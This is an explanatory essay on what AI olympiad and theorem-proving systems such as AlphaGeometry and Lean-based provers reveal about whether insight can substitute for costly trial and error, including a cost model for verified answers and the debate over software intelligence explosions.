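# What AI olympiad and theorem-proving results show about insight without costly trial and error

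## Olympiad proofs, proof checkers and the claim that insight can replace experiments

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from over 100 countries try to prove six mathematical statements. Since 2024 it has also been a public test of how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems reason. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached a silver-medal score with proofs that a program could check step by step. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached a gold-medal score with models that wrote their arguments in ordinary mathematical prose. In 2026 the work moved on to research problems with no known answer. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 machine-written manuscripts and a day later withdrew three of them over a sign error, as The Indian Express reported.

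Some people read these results as evidence about AI research, which relies mostly on experiments that use expensive computing power ("compute"). If a machine can solve a hard problem by thinking, perhaps a capable enough machine could also foresee which changes to an AI system will work and skip most of the tests. Whether the mathematics results support this idea depends a good deal on how the systems got their answers, including how many wrong ones they produced and discarded first.

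### What an olympiad problem asks for

The contest runs over two consecutive days, and contestants get four and a half hours each day for three problems. The IMO's *Regulations* allow them only writing and drawing instruments, so they can't use books, calculators or computers. The participating countries propose the problems, which must be new and come with a solution. A contestant therefore knows, unlike someone working on an open research problem, that a proof exists, that it uses only pre-university mathematics, and that a good student could plausibly find it in an afternoon.

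Each of the six problems earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. Art of Problem Solving's *International Mathematical Olympiad* explains that only a complete and correct proof earns full marks. A team's leaders and a separate group of coordinators assess each script independently against an agreed marking scheme, then meet to settle the score. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to more senior coordinators and finally to a jury of all the team leaders. About half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so around one contestant in twelve takes gold. The threshold varies with the difficulty of the paper and the strength of the field. When a company announces a "gold-medal score", it means a score that roughly the top twelfth of students reached that year.

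Many school contests mark only a final number, and there a lucky guess is worth as much as an argument. An IMO problem is different, and the second problem of 1964 shows why. It asks contestants to prove that whenever *a*, *b* and *c* are the sides of a triangle,

*a*²(*b* + *c* − *a*) + *b*²(*c* + *a* − *b*) + *c*²(*a* + *b* − *c*) ≤ 3*abc*.

Trying numbers is easy. A triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 gives 168 on the left and 180 on the right; sides 2, 3 and 4 give 63 and 72. A computer could test a billion triangles in this way and would still have said nothing about the next one. A proof covers them all at once. In this case a short one exists, because the right side minus the left side equals

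½ [(*b* + *c* − *a*)(*b* − *c*)² + (*c* + *a* − *b*)(*c* − *a*)² + (*a* + *b* − *c*)(*a* − *b*)²].

Any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, so the first factor in each product is positive. The second factor is a square, so it cannot be negative. The whole expression is therefore at least zero, as claimed. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying out, but finding it is hard, and this difference in effort recurs in everything that follows.

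Some proofs are hard to check. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took up hundreds of pages and relied on large computer calculations. Referees at *Annals of Mathematics* reviewed it for years but could not certify all of it, so Hales turned to a computer to check it.

### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

Most of the systems discussed here check proofs with Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type (the kind of thing a program may return) and a proof as a program that returns something of that type. Checking the proof then means checking that the program has the right type, which a computer can do mechanically.

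An early theorem prover from OpenAI found a proof of the 1964 problem that fits on one line. In current Lean notation, with the statement shortened and slightly rewritten, it reads:

```
theorem triangle (a b c : ℝ) (hc : a+b > c) (ha : b+c > a) (hb : c+a > b) :
    a*a*(b+c-a) + b*b*(a+c-b) + c*c*(a+b-c) ≤ 3*a*b*c := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (b-a), sq_nonneg (c-b), sq_nonneg (c-a)]
```

The first two lines state that the inequality holds for real numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that satisfy the three triangle conditions. The third line is the proof. It calls a tactic, `nlinarith`, which is a small search program for inequalities, with the hints that the squares of *b* − *a*, *c* − *b* and *c* − *a* are never negative. The tactic multiplies these facts by the triangle conditions and looks for a combination that proves the inequality, in effect rebuilding the identity above. The only creative step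 was choosing the squares, which the model did.

Lean requires the tactic to output a full chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. If every step follows from the rules, Lean accepts the theorem. If someone changes ≤ to < in the second line, Lean rejects the proof with an error. The strict version is false because the two sides are equal for an equilateral triangle. A rejection shows only that this particular proof fails, since a true statement with a bad proof also gets an error.

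A proof checker's kernel can check a proof of olympiad length in seconds, because it only follows the steps it is given and doesn't search for new ones. The check leaves almost no doubt that those steps are valid. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that a bug in the kernel could in principle let invalid reasoning through, but this is a far smaller worry than a tired referee missing an error late in a long proof.

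The weak point is the statement being proved. Lean checks that the proof establishes what the first two lines express in code, but it cannot check that those lines express what the person who typed them meant. Suppose someone adds the condition that all three sides are positive but types the three triangle inequalities the wrong way round. No numbers satisfy all these conditions, and anything follows from impossible conditions, so Lean would accept a proof of the inequality, of its opposite, or of 1 = 2. Real cases are subtler. After OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, a preprint argued that the accompanying Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper.

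Translation into Lean used to be the main obstacle. Hales estimated the work of formalizing his Kepler proof at about 20 years of human labor and some 500,000 lines. Models now do much of this translation, called autoformalization. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines. The mathematics was already known, and the achievement was making it checkable.

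### Language models, reinforcement learning and test-time compute

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes one word fragment at a time and chooses each partly at random, so two runs on the same problem can produce different proofs, one right and one wrong. It is useful for theorem proving because it can propose steps that are not on any fixed list of moves. One problem in the OpenAI work asks for a proof that a certain expression in *n* is always a perfect square. The model proposed *n* + 1 as the square root, which Lean's algebra routines then checked. Older provers, which worked through lists of permitted moves, had no good way to come up with such a term.

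In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the ones that succeeded. Programs that play chess or Go get opponents of suitable strength by playing against themselves. A prover has only a list of statements, and if all of them are too hard, it never succeeds and so never learns. OpenAI's researchers got round this by collecting statements of widely varying difficulty. The model proved a few, they retrained it on those proofs, and after eight rounds it could prove 41.2% of miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-style problems in formal language, against 29.3% for the best earlier system. This loop needs a verifier that can tell whether an answer is right and takes little enough compute to run after every attempt, and Lean is close to ideal for this.

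Test-time compute is the computation a system spends on a particular problem after its training is over. The system can use it to write a longer chain of reasoning, explore a tree of partial proofs, or try again. Suppose a model has a one in a hundred chance of proving a given statement in a single trial, where a trial means producing one candidate answer and testing it. If the trials are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. With Lean as the verifier, the system will almost always deliver a correct proof, and a reader who sees only that proof cannot tell how many attempts came before it. Without a verifier, the same 500 trials would leave about five good proofs mixed in with 495 bad ones.

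### The claim that better researchers need fewer experiments

AI developers improve their models by testing ideas. Each test takes engineering work, computing resources to train a model with the change, and more work to evaluate the result. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on the forecasting scenario AI 2027, describes the process as hit-and-miss even for staff who are good at predicting which experiments will succeed. Economists ask how well thinking can substitute for research compute, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this for four leading AI companies. If thinking substitutes well, AI systems that do AI research could improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion.

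*Takeoff Forecast* (2025), by Kokotajlo and Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives the clearest statement of the optimistic view. It uses "research taste" to mean how fast a researcher learns from experiments, both by choosing better ones and by drawing more correct conclusions from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that if the human population were a thousand or a million times larger, someone in it would have about ten times better taste than today's best researchers and could make the same progress while "requiring 10x fewer resources for AI experiments". They expect AI systems eventually to go well past that.

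Kokotajlo and Lifland call this reasoning highly speculative, and the evidence for it is thin. They asked eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person, compared with everyone at the median. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, and 3.25 times for research taste alone. These answers are guesses about a hypothetical company, and they describe people who presumably acquired much of their taste by running experiments, so they are hard to apply to a researcher who is supposed to do without experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland also acknowledge that it is hard to get reliable right answers for training a model on tasks such as predicting how an experiment will turn out. Theorem provers don't have this problem because Lean can check their proofs.

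Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a sceptic's objection that machine learning is an empirical field, so nobody can know what works without running the experiments. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, partly agrees but lists ways that much more thinking could still help. Researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them, design each one better, stop the hopeless ones early, and look for lines of progress that need little compute. As a toy example of the limiting case, Forethought imagines unlimited AI workers who simulate an experiment by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This shows that thinking can replace compute in principle, but the workers would be doing the same computation themselves, which is hardly what anyone means by insight.

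Most of the opposition to the claim that insight can replace experiments has come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are sceptical of a software-only acceleration because, as Kokotajlo and Lifland summarize their argument, software research relies on compute and data for experiments. For *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post published by Epoch AI, a University of Chicago team reviewed past improvements in AI algorithms and ran some small tests of its own. The team concluded that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". If that is right, even a brilliant researcher would not have made those advances with little compute.

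A commenter under *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* on LessWrong called this reading of the history false, because the three largest advances on the team's own list all began at tiny scale. The commenter allowed that the versions in today's models probably owe something to bigger experiments, but questioned how much those refinements added. The dispute depends on what counts as the discovery. Small experiments have often been enough to find the first working idea, but learning that it still works in a very large model has required a large run. To reduce costs much, foresight would have to replace those large runs.

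Sceptics and the AI 2027 team also disagree about timing. As Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* presents the sceptics' case, smarter researchers might get more from the same compute, but that gain would come only after AI systems were already smarter than human researchers, too late to explain how they got there. The AI 2027 team replies that many small gains come earlier and compound. It bases this partly on a list of possible gains that the post calls an armchair exercise, and partly on a survey of AI researchers, most of whom expected AI help to make them "somewhat faster" on the same compute.

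Mathematics enters this debate indirectly. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue from surveys and salaries, Forethought argues from economics and conversations with AI researchers, and neither rests the case on an olympiad medal. The link is a broader idea about reasoning. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) calls the rigour of mathematics a premier testbed for general reasoning, and on that view a system that can reason its way through a hard proof has an ability that should carry over to choosing experiments. An obvious difficulty is that mathematics has experiments of its own. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI systems in laboratories, which must wait for reactions and cope with noisy data, with mathematics, where "experiments" are cheap, fast and digital. The Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold, quoted in *AI Mathematician*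 (He, 2026), joked that mathematics is the branch of physics "where the experiments are cheap". A system that wins a medal could therefore need few trials, or it could run an enormous number of them because each is nearly free.

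## What counts as insight, and what a trial costs

To judge whether a medal-winning system had insight or only ran a great many cheap trials, we have to say what insight is. The word covers several achievements: solving a hard problem within a few trials, knowing the answer is right before checking it, having a reason that will help with other problems, and having an idea that nobody had before. A good mathematician often does all of these at once, which is probably why people ordinarily use one word for them. But it is possible to achieve some without the others, and not all of them would let an AI company run fewer experiments.

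### Ramanujan's formulas

In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk at the port of Madras with no university education, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy several pages of formulas without proofs. IMA's *Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920)*, an article from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, reproduces one of them:

1 / (1 + *q* / (1 + *q*² / (1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) · *e*^(2π/5), where *q* = *e*^(−2π).

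The fraction on the left is infinite, but its first two layers give 0.998136, which matches the right side to six digits. Hardy later wrote that such formulas had to be true, because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them".

Bruce Berndt, the University of Illinois mathematician who edited Ramanujan's notebooks, counted 3,254 results in them, according to IMSc's 2001 interview *Prof. Bruce C. Berndt*. They rarely include even a hint of a proof. An anonymous 2018 blog post, *Percentage of Ramanujan's conjectures that were proven correct*, quotes Berndt as putting the number of serious mistakes at "maybe five or ten". If the quotation is accurate, at most about one result in 300 was seriously wrong. This low error rate doesn't show how many trials Ramanujan needed, because the notebooks contain only what he chose to keep, and nobody knows how many formulas he tried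 and dropped before he wrote one down.

He was also sure of things that were false. He told Hardy he had an expression that gave the number of primes below a given number with negligible error. Hardy answered in *Hardy to Ramanujan* that the result was wrong, but that he had no reason to doubt the work on continued fractions (such as the formula above), where the difficulties were of a different kind. Hardy's obituary of Ramanujan, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, called the early work on primes "definitely wrong". Ramanujan had found the leading terms, but his approximations were much less accurate than he thought.

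One likely reason for the difference is that some claims are much easier to test by hand. A patient person can compute both sides of the formula above to 20 digits, and if the formula were false, the two values would almost certainly differ. But a claim about how an error behaves for all large numbers can be false and still look right at every number a person could check by hand. Hardy described Ramanujan's process as "mingled argument, intuition, and induction", where induction presumably means generalizing from worked examples. So some of the insight probably came from trials that took him only a little arithmetic.

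Hardy added that Ramanujan could give no coherent account of how he reached his results. In the interview, Berndt mentioned a list of 40 identities and said that the only known proofs of many of them use modular forms, a theory Ramanujan apparently did not have. Ramanujan didn't pass on his reasoning, but by Berndt's estimate the formulas led to hundreds or perhaps thousands of later articles.

Hardy guessed that at least two-thirds of the results in Ramanujan's notebooks were rediscoveries, an estimate Berndt thought much too high. A rediscovery by Ramanujan is nearly as impressive as a discovery, because he had seen so little of the literature. It is harder to give a language model the same credit, because the original paper may have been in its training data.

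### Certainty before checking

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described knowing something before checking it. In *L'Invention Mathématique*, he recalled spending fifteen days trying to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist. After black coffee and a sleepless night, he established that they did. Later, as he stepped onto an omnibus during a geological excursion, he saw that the transformations he had used to define these functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt "a perfect certainty", went on with a conversation, and verified the result when he got home.

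Poincaré warned that the feeling often deceives people without being any less vivid, and that they find out only when they try to write down the proof. Elsewhere he wrote that intuition can give neither rigour nor certainty (MacTutor, *Poincaré on intuition in mathematics*). In 1945 Jacques Hadamard, another French mathematician, built on this account and divided invention into preparation, incubation, illumination and verification, so the flash of insight still has to be checked (MacTutor, *Jacques Hadamard's mathematician's mind*). Liljedahl, who has written on mathematical invention, considers Hadamard's scheme still the most reasonable description of the process.

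Poincaré also wrote that anyone can combine known mathematical facts in new ways, but almost all the combinations are worthless, so invention consists in choosing. He considered two explanations for ideas that arrive suddenly. The unconscious mind might sense which combinations are good and form only those, or it might form a huge number blindly, with only the few that appeal to the mathematician's sense of beauty reaching consciousness. He leaned towards the second explanation, partly because his false inspirations would usually have been elegant if true. He also suspected that the earlier days of fruitless conscious work supplied the right facts to combine, since combining facts at random would take far too long.

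If he was right, a mathematician's insight is itself a search with a quick but fallible filter, and the mathematician could not say how many trials it took. His evidence was his own introspection, and he called the idea only a hypothesis. Still, it makes the contrast between people who see an answer and programs that search for one look too simple.

Asking a language model for the main idea before any proof directly tests whether it sees that idea early. *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes such a test on problems from the Putnam, an American university contest, and FIMO, a set of olympiad-style problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, answering without a long chain of reasoning first, mostly offered shallow guesses or vague hints and missed the more central techniques. Another model graded the answers, and all of these models are now old, so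 the test is weak evidence about current systems. It suggests, though, that a model that proves a theorem after long reasoning may not have had the key idea at the start.

### Seeing the move at a glance

A chess master who looks at a position and sees the winning move needs one trial. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that plays in roughly this way. The researchers took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through future moves, score every legal move in each one. They then trained a neural network to predict these 15.3 billion scores. In a new position, the network rates each legal move and plays the highest-rated one, without looking ahead at any replies. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles and reached what the researchers call grandmaster level in fast games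 against people. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions occurred in the training data, so it was not simply recalling them.

AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, shows how much search can add. The part of its network that proposes moves solved 56.1% of the puzzles on its own, while the full program solved 95.6% with 400 simulated continuations per move.

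So during a game, the searchless network needs about as few trials as the master. But scoring the moves it trained on took the equivalent of 8,864 days, or about 24 years, of running Stockfish without parallel processing. The master also needed years of play and study beforehand, but far fewer than 10 million games.

Wu's method proves geometry theorems by turning them into polynomial equations and eliminating variables. When it succeeds, one run is enough to prove the theorem. Yet few people would call that run insightful, because the computer follows the same routine for every theorem and the idea behind the routine came from the mathematician Wu Wenjun.

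François Chollet, an AI researcher, gave a general account of such cases in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires it. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill on tasks that neither it nor its developers knew in advance. Tasks count for more the more they differ from what the system has already met. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

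On this view, developers can give a program skill without making it intelligent, either by writing their own knowledge into it or by adding training data. Chollet illustrates the use of training data with a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but it would be no better at learning the next one. He also points to OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet considers a program that encodes a human solution no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof, and this seems right for a run of Wu's method.

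*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, grants that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical objection that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct one, and his distinction is still useful here because it takes into account the practice behind a good first answer.

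### The price of a verified answer

Suppose each trial succeeds with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. Let *N* be the expected number of trials up to the first success. One trial is always necessary, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the system is back where it started, so *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*. Solving this gives *N* = 1/*p*. If producing a candidate costs *g* and checking it costs *v*, the expected cost of the first verified success is

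(*g* + *v*) / *p*.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) compares language models using nearly the same formula, dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. Its formula has no separate term for checking, which is reasonable for test problems with known answers. Outside such tests, the checking term can matter more than everything else. The table uses invented but plausible prices and assumes that the check never errs, which is nearly true of Lean but not of a model or a person.

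| Chance of success *p* | Generation *g* | Checking *v* | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $0.50 | $0.001 | about $501 |
| 0.1 | $0.50 | $0.001 | about $5 |
| 0.001 | $0.50 | $10,000 | about $10 million |
| 0.1 | $0.50 | $10,000 | about $100,000 |

Better guesses cut the cost a hundredfold with either check, but that saves only $496 when the check is cheap and $9.9 million when it is expensive. It is therefore worth paying for more reasoning when checks are expensive. Suppose a longer chain of reasoning costs $1,000 per candidate and raises *p* from 0.001 to 0.1. The total falls from $10 million to about $110,000 with the expensive check, but rises from $501 to about $10,000 with the cheap one, where it makes more sense to keep guessing without the extra reasoning.

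There is some evidence that extra trials can make up for lower ability when checking an answer takes little effort. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a small model, Tmax-9B, attempted command-line tasks, each with an automatic verifier. It solved 55.1% on the first try and 84.0% within 32 tries. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, solved 72.8% on the first try. With 32 tries each, GLM-5.2 was still 8 percentage points ahead.

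Knowing which answers are right before checking them saves money in a different way, by cutting the number of checks. In the case with *p* = 0.001 and a $10,000 check, a system that always recognizes its own correct answers writes a thousand candidates for $500, sends one to be checked, and pays about $10,500 in total. If it never misses a correct answer but only one in ten of the answers it is sure of is right, it needs ten checks and pays about $100,500, almost exactly what it would pay with a one in ten chance of success on every try. So if generating guesses is cheap, a system that guesses poorly but judges its guesses well can be as economical as one that guesses well.

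### Training as trials paid for in advance

The formula leaves out how the system came to have its *p*. If training costs *T* and the trained system goes on to solve *M* problems, each problem should carry a share of the bill:

*T*/*M* + (*g* + *v*)/*p*.

If a system reaches *p* = 0.1 after ten million checked trials in training, at the low price of $0.501 each, training costs about $5 million. Spread over a million later problems, this adds $5 to each. Spread over the six problems of one olympiad, it adds $835,000 to each. A report that the finished system "needed only ten trials" to solve a problem would be accurate but badly misleading about the system, because it would leave out the ten million trials in training.

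"Few trials at test time" and "few trials ever" are therefore different claims. Few trials at test time can be enough for someone who only wants problems solved, since the training is already paid for. The training trials also matter to someone who hopes to get the same ability in a field where every check is expensive. At $10,000 a check, the same ten million training trials would cost about $100 billion. The last row of the table, where guesses are good and checks are expensive, may describe a system that nobody could afford to train this way.

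The obvious solution is to train a system where checks take little time and money, then use it where they take a lot. This works only if what the system learns carries over between fields. For the same reason, a large amount of training does not settle whether a system has insight. If ten million algebra trials improved its guesses in chemistry, they would be well worth running. If *p* in chemistry were still low after all that training, it would be a sign that the system had "bought" skill in Chollet's sense. Solving more algebra problems would not show which was the case.

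### Where independence fails

The figure of 1/*p* trials depends on every trial having the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier ones. For a fixed model and a fixed problem this can be nearly true, because each run draws its words at random. But nobody knows *p* for a new problem, and an average over other problems is a poor estimate of it.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports three runs of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model, on 581 tasks that involved writing formal specifications for programs. Its success rates were 57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6%. If the model had the same chance of about 57% on every task, it would have solved 92% of them at least once and 18% all three times. It actually solved 75.6% at least once and 34.8% all three times. Some tasks were easy for it and others nearly impossible, so the extra runs solved fewer additional tasks than the average rate would suggest.

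In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyzed repeated trials by small language models on 128 competition problems. On each problem, the chance that every trial had failed fell exponentially as the number of trials grew, as the independent-trials formula predicts. The average over all problems fell much more slowly, because a small group of problems had a tiny chance of success per trial (*p*).

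For example, suppose *p* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after *k* trials is then 1/(*k* + 1), so one in a hundred remains after 99 trials. If every problem had the average *p* of one half, 99 failures in a row would almost never happen. The expected number of trials for a problem is 1/*p*, and its average over all the problems is infinite. In practice people stop at a set limit, so a list of successes makes the method seem to need fewer trials than it does, because the problems that would have needed the most are missing.

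For some problems *p* may be zero, or too small to matter. If it is zero, no number of tries is enough. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested models on arithmetic in ordinary base 10 and in unfamiliar number bases, under 320 combinations of model, base, operation and number length. After 32 tries at each problem, 85 of the combinations still had unsolved problems. One model solved none of the long multiplications in base 7.

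Repeated answers also waste trials. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), two small models answered each of 500 competition problems 24 times, and nearly half of their wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer. *UpSkill* (2026) corrects for such overlap with an "effective number of attempts", a measure borrowed from survey sampling. The usual version divides the number of trials *k* by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between trials. With *r* = 0.1, 500 trials count as about ten independent ones. The correction is crude, but it explains why developers try to make attempts differ and don't just run more of them.

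Trials can also depend on each other by design. A good experimenter learns from each failure, so *p* rises along the way and 1/*p* overstates the expected number of trials. Language models don't get this benefit automatically. When the two small models in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* could see their earlier attempts, they repeated wrong answers 2.7 to 4.2 times as often as they would have under independent sampling. In one comparison, feedback on the attempts cut the share of retries that repeated a mistake from 65.0% to 52.5% and raised the share that fixed it from 19.8% to 29.5%.

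## AlphaGeometry: a model proposes constructions and a rule engine does the deduction

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, came close to the level of IMO gold medallists in plane geometry, one part of the contest. It pairs a symbolic engine, which applies fixed rules and does all the deduction, with a small language model that only suggests points to add to the figure. Researchers can run the engine without the model or replace the model with something else, so geometry is a good field for measuring what each part contributes.

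### The loop

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, explain the system with a school theorem: if a triangle *ABC* has *AB* = *AC*, then the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. The engine first applies rules of the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one", such as the rule that two triangles with three matching sides also have matching angles. With only three points in the figure, it finds nothing useful to compare, so it runs out of new facts and stops.

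Now the language model reads the problem and writes one construction, the midpoint *D* of *BC*. The engine starts again on the larger figure. It has *AB* = *AC* from the problem and *BD* = *DC* from the midpoint, and triangles *ABD* and *ACD* share the side *AD*. All three sides match, so the angles at *B* and *C* are equal and the loop ends.

*D* is an auxiliary construction, a point that the proof uses but that appears in neither the given facts nor the goal. The engine cannot introduce such a point, because its rules only relate points already in the figure, and there are infinitely many points one could add. A person can prove this theorem without *D* by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image, so whether a problem needs a construction depends partly on the rules available.

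The engine also does algebra. It treats the direction of each line as an unknown number and each fact about angles as an equation. If one fact gives *a* + *c* = 2*b* and another gives *a* + *c* = 2*d*, then *b* = *d*, which may mean that two lines are parallel. The engine solves all these equations together, passes the results back to the rules, and repeats until neither the rules nor the algebra produces anything new. This usually takes seconds, and at most a few minutes.

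On an olympiad problem the first suggestion usually fails, so AlphaGeometry tries many. The model writes 32 constructions, and the engine runs on each. If the engine finds no proof, the model suggests 32 more constructions for each figure with its added construction. The program then keeps the 512 sequences of constructions to which the model assigns the highest probability, a method called beam search. The search can run for 16 rounds, so it tries at most about 230,000 candidates per problem.

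### A hundred million proofs from random figures

A model needs examples to learn which points are useful, but few human proofs exist in a form that a geometry program can read. Trinh and colleagues therefore made their own examples. A program drew a random figure by adding points one at a time with standard constructions, and the engine derived everything it could from the figure. For each derived fact, a traceback procedure worked backwards through the deductions to find the smallest part of the figure that the proof needed.

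Suppose the random figure contains an acute triangle *ABC*, the foot *D* of the perpendicular from *B* to *AC*, the foot *E* of the perpendicular from *C* to *AB*, and the point *H* where the two perpendiculars cross. One fact that follows is that *AH* is perpendicular to *BC*. Stating this requires only *A*, *B*, *C* and *H*, but proving it by angles also requires *D* and *E*. The right angles at *D* and *E* put *A*, *E*, *H* and *D* on one circle and *B*, *C*, *D* and *E* on another, so angles *BAH*, *EDB* and *ECB* are equal. Angle *ECB* is 90° minus the angle at *B*, so *AH* is perpendicular to *BC*.

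The traceback shows that *D* and *E* are used in the proof but not in the statement, so the program moves them from the problem to the solution. In the resulting training example, the model sees *A*, *B*, *C*, *H* and the goal, and has to learn to add *D* and *E*.

The program ran on 100,000 processors for 72 hours, or more than 800 years of processor time. It sampled nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions and produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which involved an auxiliary construction. The model trained first on the whole set and then on those 9 million. When Trinh and colleagues left out the first stage, the score fell from 25 problems to 21, which suggests that a model proposes better points once it has seen what this particular engine can deduce.

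None of the 30 test problems appeared in the training data, so the model could not have memorized their solutions. People supplied knowledge through the engine and the list of allowed constructions. Bordg (2026), in *The Topological Dual of a Dataset*, points out that the first AlphaGeometry's 75 deduction rules are high-level theorems that people wrote in as true, and that the engine has no formal proof of soundness, meaning that it can never derive something false. The engine verifies proofs quickly but is less trustworthy than Lean.

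### What the 25 solved problems depended on

Trinh and colleagues ran several reduced versions of the system on a test set of 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 onwards that they could translate into the engine's language.

| Version | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Deduction rules without algebra | 7 |
| Full engine, no added points | 14 |
| Full engine, GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Full engine, hand-written heuristics for adding points | 18 |
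| AlphaGeometry with 20% of the training data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry with a beam of 8 instead of 512 | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry with 2 rounds instead of 16 | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

By a conversion of contest marks into solved problems, an average silver medallist would have solved 22.9 and an average gold medallist 25.9.

AlphaGeometry first runs the rule engine on the original figure, so the 25 problems it solved include the 14 that the engine solves alone. The model and the search together added the other 11. Limited to two rounds of search, the program tests at most 1,056 candidates and solved seven problems that the engine could not. The other 14 rounds, with up to 229,000 more candidates, added four. For most of the 11, the model's suggestions were good enough that about a thousand tries sufficed, though that is still far from seeing the right point at once.

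AlphaGeometry found that its translated version of a 2004 problem contained an unnecessary condition, so it had proved a more general theorem. The engine's traceback identified the unused condition, although this sounds like the model's work.

The true score may be 24. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found that the published proof for Problem 1 of 2020 assumes at its ninth step that three points lie on a line, which no earlier step proves. They suspect a programming mistake.

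### AlphaGeometry 2

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that improved every part of the system. Its language can express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%, because it can also describe moving points and linear equations between angles or lengths. It still can't express solid geometry, inequalities or figures with a variable number of points. The share of problems solved rose from 54% to 84%, or from 27 to 42 of the 50 the team counted after splitting some in two.

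The engine became several hundred times faster. On 25 problems that it cannot finish without extra points, the average time to derive everything it could fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds. It can also now handle one point under two names. To show that *X*, where lines *a* and *b* cross, lies on a certain circle, it is sometimes easier to take a point *X′* where *a* meets the circle and prove that *X′* lies on *b*. Both points are then where *a* and *b* cross, so they are the same point. The old engine could not use this argument because it assumed that points with different names were different.

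The new language model is based on Google's Gemini and was trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems, half of them with auxiliary points. Before it proposes anything, it receives a list of what the engine has derived so far and what else appears to be true in the diagram. Several models search at once with different settings. When an attempt fails, the program saves any new facts about the original figure to a shared database that the other search trees can use.

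AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 at the 2024 IMO, where it and AlphaProof together earned a silver-medal score. The problem gives a triangle *ABC*, with *I* the centre of its inscribed circle and *K* and *L* the midpoints of *AC* and *AB*, and asks for a proof that two angles add up to 180°. The midpoints have no obvious connection with *I*, and a student would typically resort to trigonometry or coordinates. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point *E* on the line *BI* such that the angle *AEB* is a right angle. The midpoint of the longest side of a right-angled triangle is equally far from all three corners, so *L* is equally far from *A*, *B* and *E*. The engine then found the similar triangles that complete the proof. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives the time as 19 seconds, counted from when the system received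 the problem, which people had translated by hand into its formal language.

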